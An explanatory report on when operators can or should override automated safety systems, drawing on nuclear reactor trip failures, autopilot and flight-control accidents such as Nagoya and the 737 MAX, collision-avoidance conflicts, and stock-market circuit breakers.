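The reactor had already failed to trip automatically three days earlier. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* records that an operator happened to trip it by hand about three seconds after the automatic signal failed. Everyone assumed the automatic system had worked, and the company restarted the reactor. The company found the first failure only on 26 February, when NRC inquiries prompted it to look again at a computer printout. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

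Single breakers had already stuck at four other plants. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended in 1974 that plants clean and inspect them every six months at first. After Salem, the NRC required plants with this kind of equipment to send the automatic signal to both devices and to test each one separately. It also required every plant to have a programme for analysing unscheduled shutdowns and deciding when a restart was safe, which addressed the mistake of 22 February.

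### The 1984 rule

In June 1984 the NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* mandated backup equipment in case a reactor fails to trip. The equipment must differ from the normal trip system and work independently of it. In pressurised-water reactors, it must automatically start an emergency water supply to the steam generators and stop the turbine. Some designs must also have a second automatic means of dropping the control rods.

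Although operators had stopped the reactor at Salem manually, NRC staff developing the rule held that safety should not depend on operators during the first ten minutes of an accident, even for a manual trip. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* explains that if nobody acted, pressure could exceed the acceptable limit in 47, 70 or 100 seconds, depending on the reactor's manufacturer. At Salem the reactor was at low power, and the operators were already at the right control panel for the start-up. At full power, the same 30-second delay would have left less margin, and the crew might have struggled to see what was wrong.

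Boiling-water reactors, the other main US type, still depended on operators. In the more severe scenario the staff considered, operators had about two minutes to start injecting a solution of boron, which absorbs neutrons. The staff assumed operators would fail between 5 and 50 per cent of the time, depending on how long they had.

The NRC later judged the rule effective, but part of the improvement came from plants needing the trip system less often. Automatic trips fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to one every two years after 1997. By the same calculation as for the chemical reactor, a trip system that failed twice in 10,000 demands, as the staff estimated in 1983, would fail about once every 1,250 reactor-years at four demands a year. At half a demand a year, the same equipment would fail once every 10,000 reactor-years.

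The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* argues that the rule was "too little, too late" and that other measures had already reduced the danger. The fall in trips gives this criticism some support, although the NRC had urged plants to reduce trips when it issued the rule.

### Three Mile Island

Four years before Salem, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overrode a safety system that was working. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open when it should have closed. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the power to open it was off.

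Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace it, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system, and feared that it would fill completely. No instrument showed the level around the core, and they assumed that a full pressuriser meant a covered core. So they cut back the emergency water. They also turned off the main cooling pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partially melted, as NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes. The small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

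The chain reaction had stopped within moments, so decay heat caused the damage. The accident would probably have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. Like the workers at La Porte, they had a real measurement and a plausible but wrong explanation for it.

The NRC responded within weeks. On 11 April, NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-06* (1979) told other plants to instruct operators not to override automatic safety features "without careful review of plant conditions". This relied heavily on the judgement of operators who might misunderstand those conditions, as the crew at Three Mile Island had. Three days later, NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) replaced it for reactors designed by Westinghouse. The new bulletin required operators to leave the safety features running unless doing so would make the plant unsafe, and not to rely on a single reading when they could check another.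 NRC's *Bulletin 79-08* (1979) gave the same instructions for boiling-water reactors.

The Westinghouse bulletin also specified when operators could stop the high-pressure emergency pumps after low pressure had started them. They could do so once both low-pressure pumps had delivered enough water for at least 20 minutes, or once the high-pressure pumps had run for 20 minutes and the cooling water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure. If that margin later fell below 50 degrees, they had to restart the pumps. A rising water level in the pressuriser was not enough to meet these conditions. Operators could also stop the pumps if continued pumping threatened the reactor vessel, so the regulator kept the override for cases in which the automation could do harm.

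The NRC did not similarly restrict starting protection by hand. The same bulletin told operators to begin emergency injection manually if the pressure fell to the trigger point, and to close a backup valve if a relief valve stuck open. Operators could add protection on fairly slight evidence but needed much more to remove it, which is sensible at a plant where unnecessary cooling is usually less dangerous than too little.

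An override can also outlast the reason for using it. Three months before the accident, NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (December 1978) warned of plants where staff had overridden a signal to ventilate the reactor's containment building. Without realising it, they had also prevented the ventilation valves from closing automatically in an emergency, and the control room had no continuous indication of this. In a 1980 bulletin, NRC told every operating plant to check what its safety equipment would do when someone reset the signal that had started it. Otherwise, an operator who meant only to clear an alarm might also turn off the equipment keeping the core cool.

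## Disconnecting and overriding an autopilot

Pilots can take control back from an autopilot by pressing a disconnect button, which switches it off, or by pushing or pulling the controls hard enough to overpower it. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), guidance from the US aviation regulator, uses "override" only for the second method, in which a crew opposes an automatic function without first disengaging it.

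Pilots need to be able to disconnect an autopilot with a button and to override it by force on the controls, because a pilot who sees another aircraft ahead will pull on the controls before feeling for a button. On many aircraft, enough force also disconnects the autopilot. On others, or in certain modes, the autopilot stays on, and a pilot who feels the aircraft respond can easily assume that it has disconnected. The pilot and the autopilot may then move different parts of the tail in opposite directions.

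On a typical airliner, the control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. In front of them is the horizontal stabiliser, which is larger and moves more slowly. Adjusting the stabiliser, known as trimming, saves the pilot from holding the column in position. On the Airbus A300-600, the stabiliser has about three times the surface area of the elevators, according to FAA's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*. If a pilot pushes the elevators one way while the stabiliser moves the other, the stabiliser will eventually overpower the elevators.

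### Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600, was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around levers on the throttles. In a go-around, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away to try again. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off, leaving it above its descent path.

The captain noticed the mistake and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode and get back down to the path. The first officer pushed the column forward, but he also engaged the autopilot, apparently because he was struggling to hold the path. Because go-around mode was still selected, the autopilot began to raise the nose for a climb. The first officer could have cancelled go-around mode by selecting almost any other mode except landing mode, the obvious choice for someone trying to land.

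As the first officer pushed the elevators down, the autopilot moved the stabiliser the other way. According to NTSB (1994), the US accident investigator, the stabiliser took 18 seconds to reach its limit, and the autopilot stayed on for another 12. The first officer tried the trim switch on his control wheel, but it did not work while the autopilot was engaged in this mode. He would have had little indication of why the column was so heavy. The A300 made a distinctive sound when a pilot trimmed it with the switches, but not when the autopilot did. The stabiliser position indicators were on the central pedestal, out of view of a pilot looking ahead, and were hard to read at night.

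The autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed at its nose-up limit. The aircraft had also slowed, so a stall-protection function called alpha floor automatically increased thrust. An A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust tilts the nose up. The captain took over at just over 500 feet without knowing where the stabiliser was. He first tried to continue the landing, then called for a go-around. The added thrust raised the nose to more than 50 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 1,700 feet, stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

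Nothing on the aircraft at Nagoya had failed. In most modes, a push of 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot, but Airbus had excluded the landing and go-around modes, so no amount of force would have disconnected it. One argument for making an autopilot hard to disconnect near the ground is that an accidental disconnection there leaves the crew little time to react. FAA guidance still accepts a higher force threshold for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, but a pilot can overcome a higher threshold by pushing harder.

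### A modification classed as "recommended"

Crews had already survived the same conflict at least three times. In 1985 the crew of an A300 pushed against an autopilot that was holding altitude, and the nose rose to 24 degrees before they recovered. In January 1989 a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around levers, as the first officer did at Nagoya. His A300 slowed to 94 knots with its nose more than 35 degrees up, and he recovered by turning the manual trim wheel. In February 1991 an Airbus A310 near Moscow pitched up to about 88 degrees and stalled, then climbed and dived repeatedly. The FAA records that its crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still on, but it had disengaged and left the stabiliser far out of position.

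Airbus responded with a software change that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force to the controls, provided the aircraft was above 400 feet. It offered the change to airlines in June 1993, ten months before the accident, but classed it as "recommended", a category associated with operational benefits or passenger comfort. China Airlines decided to wait to install it until the flight control computers needed repair. Airbus had also sent airlines a summary of the earlier incidents, but the accident investigators found that it lacked the detail airlines needed to understand the danger.

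The operating manual warned that the autopilot would keep trimming against a pilot who opposed it, and told pilots to disconnect it at once if it behaved abnormally. The Japanese investigation focused mainly on the crew's errors, but the Aircraft Accident Commission's *Safety Recommendations* called for a design that would let crews control the aircraft safely by force at any altitude and in any phase of flight. The commission reasoned that people think less well under stress and that training is of limited help with rarely used functions. The earlier incidents support this reasoning, since several crews had made much the same mistake.

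### The directives and the 1996 report

In August 1994, the French regulator, DGAC, required airlines to modify A310 and A300-600 autopilots so that, above 400 feet, they disconnect when a pilot applies force to the controls. A 1996 revision of the directive, *Autopilot overriding protection*, gave airlines 24 months from the original date to comply. It also required a test of the force disconnection every 4,000 flight hours on certain older A300s.

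At the end of August 1994, the NTSB objected that the stabiliser could still move to its limit below 400 feet. A separate French directive extended the disconnection to heights below 400 feet in 1996.

In November 1994 the FAA gave US operators ten days to add a warning to their flight manuals and 60 days to modify the computers for which parts were available. Airbus had not yet developed a modification for the rest. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1994) proposed allowing 24 months to modify those, at an estimated cost of $110 to $4,250 for each of 51 US aircraft. Even the higher figure is small for an airliner, so cost was probably less of an obstacle than the belief that the change could wait.

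The accident also prompted a wider study, the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). A team of regulators and researchers examined aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker and found similar weaknesses in all. Pilots often said that their automation surprised them and that they had to ask what it was doing or would do next.

The team challenged an assumption behind many designs, that a pilot in trouble will turn the automation off and fly by hand. Some crews instead turned to the autopilot for help, and a disconnect button is little help to a pilot who does that. The first officer at Nagoya engaged the autopilot when he was having difficulty, and the crew of an A310 tried to engage theirs moments before the plane crashed near Bucharest in 1995.

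The team also described why airlines tend to delay modifications like Airbus's. The manufacturer often pays for a change that a regulator orders, but the airline often pays if the manufacturer only recommends it. Airlines therefore have a reason to wait until an accident or a directive forces them to act. But the team worried that ordering every improvement might discourage manufacturers from developing them. It asked the FAA to look for incentives and to review the autopilots on all large transport aircraft. Hansard (1997) puts the total number of recommendations at 51.

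### When the autopilot lets go

Airbus's change would probably have saved Flight 140, and the NTSB thought so too. But disconnecting an autopilot by forcing the controls can itself be dangerous, because the pilot is pushing or pulling hard when the resistance disappears.

On 14 September 1999, a Falcon 900B business jet was carrying a Greek government delegation from Athens to Bucharest. Soon after take-off, a light indicated a fault in the unit that makes the control column heavier at high speed. The same warning had appeared on earlier flights, and the captain took it for an indicator fault. He briefly disconnected the autopilot, judged the forces on the column to be normal and switched the autopilot back on. But the unit had probably failed in its low-speed setting, which made the controls too light for the speeds the jet reached later.

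The Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate's *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (2000) reconstructs what probably happened next. The autopilot was about to level the jet off at around 15,000 feet when controllers cleared it to 5,000. Somebody entered the new altitude, so the autopilot continued the descent. The captain saw that the aircraft wasn't levelling off and gently pulled the column to help. The autopilot used the stabiliser to correct for his pull, as it would for a gust, and he pulled harder. The first autopilot computer then reached a safety limit and disengaged. For about a fifth of a second, while control passed to the second computer, the resistance dropped sharply, and the captain's pull jerked the nose up. He pushed the column forward, and the second computer disengaged too.

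The jet pitched up and down ten times in 24 seconds, with forces ranging from 4.7 times gravity downwards to more than three times gravity upwards. Passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling, and seven died. The captain regained control and landed. The investigators calculated that if the feel unit had been working, the strongest force he applied to the controls would have moved the elevators about 4 degrees instead of 14.

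Two similar upsets occurred in the United States. According to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards*, four people were injured in 1996 when the captain of an MD-11 airliner pulled back on the column and then disconnected the autopilot. In October 1999, less than a month after the Greek accident, another Falcon 900B pitched up and down while levelling off. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Dassault Falcon 900B N523AC, Saturday 9 October 1999* notes that neither the autopilot manual nor the flight manual had contained an explicit instruction not to override the autopilot by hand.

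### The 2006 rule

The FAA rewrote its autopilot standard in April 2006, twelve years after the Nagoya crash. Dassault, which makes the Falcon 900B, had argued that a pilot's override is not a normal event. It supported reasonable protection against overrides but stressed that pilots have to know their systems and follow procedure. The FAA replied in the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) that pilots had not always followed their training, and that the result of an override had to be safe whatever the reason for it.

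The classification matters because the rule limits transients, the unwanted disturbances to an aircraft that can occur when an automatic function disengages. Under normal conditions, only a "minor" transient is acceptable, one that crews can handle easily and that causes passengers some discomfort at most. Under rare or abnormal conditions, the rule allows a "significant" transient, which may cause non-fatal injuries. If the FAA had accepted Dassault's view, a design that injured passengers whenever a pilot pulled against the autopilot might have complied. Transport Canada objected to defining the limit by injuries because inspectors could interpret it differently. The FAA kept the definition because it matched the hazard classes it uses for equipment failures.

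eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the current text of the rule, requires a quick disconnect control for the autopilot on both control wheels, and one for automatic thrust on the thrust levers. The guidance adds that pilots should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without changing their grip. Manufacturers have to assess what would happen if the button failed. They may need to provide a second means of disconnection, and a circuit breaker does not count as one.

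When the autopilot disengages, a light and a distinctive sound must alert both pilots. Because an aircraft in flight cannot stop, disengagement only helps if the pilots can control the aircraft they get back. At Nagoya, the aircraft was not in a state the pilots could control.

Under the rule on override force, the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force to the controls. According to FAA guidance, a manufacturer can comply by designing the autopilot to disconnect under a force that shows an intention to overpower it, but not when a pilot climbing into the seat bumps the column. On some aircraft, a disconnect force of 25 pounds has proved suitable outside the approach.

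A pilot can push steadily with a force just below any disconnect threshold. Under the guidance, the automatic trim should therefore not run against such a push if this would make the aircraft pitch dangerously once the autopilot disengaged. An autopilot that doesn't disconnect under force must still be safe when the pilot opposes it for a long time and then suddenly lets go. The trim provision addresses what went wrong at Nagoya, and the limits on transients address what happened to the Falcon.

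The guidance also covers autopilots that hide a growing problem. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot can hold the aircraft level until it reaches the limit of its control authority and disengages, at which point the aircraft rolls. The FAA wants an alert well before that, a principle it calls "bark before bite", so that the crew can take hold of the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves.

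The rule applies only to new designs and some significant changes to existing ones, so many older autopilots never had to meet it. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 18/2006* (2006) proposed nearly the same text for Europe.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The sentence on override force applies to autopilots. The system that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners worked only when the autopilot was off.

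The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engines made the controls feel lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When a sensor indicated a steep angle with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down in ordinary flight.

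Pilots had fewer ways to interrupt MCAS than they might have expected. Disconnecting the autopilot did not stop it. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back triggered switches that cut off electric trim pushing the nose down. The NTSB's letter on Nagoya had listed such switches among the protections that Boeing and Douglas aircraft offered and the A300 lacked. Boeing made MCAS bypass them because a pilot close to a stall might already be pulling back, and the switches would then have disabled MCAS when it was needed. This made sense for a real stall, but when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, pilots could no longer stop the trim by pulling back, their most natural reaction.

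Pilots could still interrupt MCAS in two ways. The trim switches on the control wheel stopped it, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. A pair of cutout switches on the central pedestal kept it off, but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. On the previous generation of 737s, pilots could cut off the automatic trim separately and keep their electric switches.

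Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In that time, at 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, less than half of the full movement, which took a little over nine seconds. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The NTSB pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing's tests had simulated the stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault behind it. In both accidents, the fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to deal with several problems at once.

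Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times with his trim switches before handing control to the first officer. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely.

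Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots about the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The override worked only if pilots diagnosed the fault quickly and controlled their speed while warnings pointed to other problems. A safety assessment should not have counted on pilots doing this. Some pilots and commentators blamed the crews, with some justification. The cutout switches were part of a standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and the earlier Lion Air crew had shown that they worked. The Ethiopian crew also left the thrust high, which made the wheel harder to turn.

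China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. A parked aircraft is already in a safe state, so regulators could stop the whole fleet without the technical difficulties its pilots had faced, but they needed evidence to justify doing so. The FAA initially said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, and changed its position when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two accidents were similar.

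The US grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020, the FAA's airworthiness directive 2020-24-02 required new software that compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS may now activate only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and it may not move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. This last limit matters most for the override, because pilots can keep control by pulling back on the column before they have worked out what is wrong.

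Airlines also had to reroute some trim wiring, adopt new procedures, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers again. The FAA separately required simulator training, which Boeing had tried to avoid when it introduced the MAX.

### Limits that pilots cannot push through

Some aircraft have flight envelope protection, which restricts what pilots can do. On Airbus models from the A320 onwards, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which normally prevent the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding a load of 2.5 times gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. The controls on Boeing's 777 and 787 also resist a pilot who approaches such limits, but the pilot can overcome the resistance with extra force.

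The main benefit of hard limits is that a frightened pilot can pull back fully without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. Captain Chesley Sullenberger did this just before ditching an A320 in the Hudson River in 2009, and the aircraft did not stall. The NTSB noted, however, that the protection weakened the effect of his final attempt to raise the nose.

Opponents argue that a pilot may have a good reason to exceed a limit. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a dive of about 30,000 feet over the Pacific by pulling roughly five times gravity. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. A computer that allowed only half that load might have kept them in the dive too long. However, an aircraft with envelope protection would probably not have rolled into the dive, which makes the example less decisive.

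A more serious objection is that the computers can act on faulty data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief, false readings of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The flight computers' filter for such errors could miss two false readings 1.2 seconds apart. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. The captain was flying by hand and pulled back immediately, but at first the aircraft didn't respond. A second, smaller plunge followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

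Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and Airbus redesigned the filter. But other sensor faults could have a similar effect. In November 2014, frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao caused its stall protection to push the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The European regulator then told crews of similar aircraft to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened, which disables the protection.

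Pilots can override envelope protection indirectly, by removing the data it depends on. The evidence probably favours hard limits, since false activations have been very rare and stalls regularly kill people. It also suggests that manufacturers should provide a quick, clearly marked way to turn the protection off, so that crews don't have to improvise one.

### Commands that pilots should not override

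Collision-avoidance systems raise a different problem, because on most aircraft they only issue instructions, which the pilots carry out. When two airliners get dangerously close, their systems coordinate by radio and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of what it is instructed to do.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone with some of his equipment out of service, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the 757's system issued one to descend. The 757's crew followed their system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft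 descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

At Überlingen, the controller didn't know what the systems had ordered, and the Tupolev's crew had been trained with documents that were unclear about which instruction took priority. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend when their system's instruction was to climb. The violent manoeuvre that avoided the collision injured about 100 people. Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to clarify the rules, but ICAO had not done so by the time of the Überlingen collision.

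In 2003 ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow an order from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must stop trying to direct the aircraft until the danger has passed. The argument for this is strong, because the systems on the two aircraft exchange information directly and update it every second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. A pilot who ignores the order in favour of their own judgement also endangers the other aircraft, whose crew is relying on them to follow it.

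Yet the system can't detect aircraft without a working transponder, and it can't take into account what a pilot sees through the window. ICAO therefore lets pilots disregard an order if following it would endanger the aircraft. The software can also be too slow to adapt when one crew disobeys. At Überlingen, it never reversed the 757's order to descend, even though the Tupolev was descending too. A later version, which the European Union made compulsory for most airliners by December 2015, is better at detecting this situation and reversing an order.

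The system's calculations assume that pilots will begin responding within five seconds. If the autopilot is on, they may have to force the controls against it to respond that quickly, which FAA guidance lists as one reason a pilot might override an autopilot without disconnecting it first. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre itself, but the pilots can still disconnect it and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

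## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

Unlike a pilot, an exchange can stop everything where it is. During a halt, nobody can buy or sell, so prices don't move, but people who need cash have to wait and everyone keeps the risks they already hold.

Markets use circuit breakers to pause trading for everybody when prices move past a set threshold. These address panics, in which every order may be intentional. When one firm's computers are sending orders that nobody intended, a separate mechanism, the kill switch, cancels that firm's unexecuted orders regardless of price movements.

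### The first circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which institutions limited their losses by selling stock-index futures as prices fell. These futures are contracts whose value follows a whole index, so selling them is a quick way to reduce exposure to the market. Each round of sales lowered prices, which triggered more sales under the strategy.

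In January 1988, a presidential task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers that would halt stocks, options and futures together, because the three had behaved as a single market during the October 1987 crash. It argued that a pause would give investors time to think and brokers time to collect what their customers owed, and would let exchanges publicise a shortage of buyers in the hope of attracting more. Trading had broken down during the crash anyway, with some stocks opening hours late and overloaded systems delaying orders, so the choice was partly between planned and unplanned halts.

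The exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers later in 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12 per cent, halted trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points halted it for two. As share prices rose, these thresholds came to represent smaller percentage falls. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points, but when the breaker first halted the market, on 27 October 1997, 350 points was only about 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed after half an hour, and the Dow reached the 550-point threshold less than half an hour later, which closed the market early. In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

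### A five-second pause

Those thresholds were too high to halt trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow plunged nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. This was a fall of a little over 9 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered the market-wide breaker, because the rules did not require a halt for a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m.

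The staff of two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stocks, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They traced the start to 2:32, when a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The manager's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

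This rule works only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, soon began passing the same contracts back and forth. If that raised the volume to 50,000, the program would try to sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had appeared.

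The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange that lists the E-mini, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting* explains that CME designed the safeguard to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next.

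After the pause, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the E-mini began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. This makes it more plausible that the pause helped, although prices may simply have fallen far enough to attract buyers. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA notes that the number of orders waiting near the market price stayed much lower than before. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* says it worried that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

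The pause applied only to futures. Trading in individual stocks continued, and many automated traders had withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said the orders had contributed to the crash.

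### Limits on single stocks

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any large company's stock that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause began only after someone had traded at a bad price, so in 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents such trades.

The system sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band is 10 per cent for most smaller companies. Bands are wider for very cheap shares and, for many stocks, just before the close.

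Pausing trading in one security can disrupt the pricing of others. On 24 August 2015 the system imposed nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly on exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares but trade like a single stock. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. The pauses often prevented them from doing both, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

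### The halts of March 2020

The flash crash also led exchanges to tighten the market-wide breaker. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020) reports a consensus after 2010 that the breaker should have halted trading. The exchanges lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500, which represents the market better than the Dow's 30 companies.

The current thresholds are falls in the index of 7, 13 and 20 per cent from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

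These rules first halted the market in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus drove it down past the 7 per cent threshold four times in eight trading days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records the time of each halt to the second.

| Date in March 2020 | Threshold crossed | Reopening began | S&P 500 at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 9:49:13 | down 7.6% |
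| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9:50:44 | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 9:45:01 | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 13:11:17 | down 5.2% |

The halts did not prevent large losses, and on three of the four days the index closed below the threshold. Because circuit breakers are not meant to hold prices up, the working group looked instead at how steady prices were after trading resumed. It found that second-to-second price swings quickly subsided. All the stocks in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm.

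This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The group consisted of the exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and advisers from large trading firms, so it was largely judging its own rules. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening bell, when prices are usually most volatile, and prices would probably have settled somewhat without a halt.

The group did find flaws. CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. CME has since changed its rules so that futures reopen five minutes before stocks, which gives stock traders a futures price to refer to.

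Preparations for a test in 2019 had revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening the morning after a 20 per cent fall closed the market for the day. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. In 2022 the SEC made the thresholds permanent, after they had been a pilot scheme for almost a decade.

### Whether a threshold attracts prices

Critics of circuit breakers argue that selling speeds up as prices near the threshold, because investors who fear being locked in try to sell before trading halts. Economists call this the magnet effect.

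Critics of trading halts often cite China's circuit breaker. Introduced on 1 January 2016, it paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening, and when trading resumed after the pause, the loss reached 7 per cent in a minute or two. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of trading.

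The two thresholds were so close together that anybody who wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to hurry. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese share prices had also fallen sharply the previous summer, when there was no circuit breaker. The episode is good evidence against setting thresholds two percentage points apart, and weaker evidence against circuit breakers in general.

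A theoretical paper, "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", explains how the effect could arise even if nobody panics. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and his co-authors compared a model market that has a breaker with an identical one that doesn't. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they have to borrow less as a halt becomes likely. That leaves investors who are more pessimistic to set the price. MIT Sloan reports that in the model the breaker generally lowers prices and volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold.

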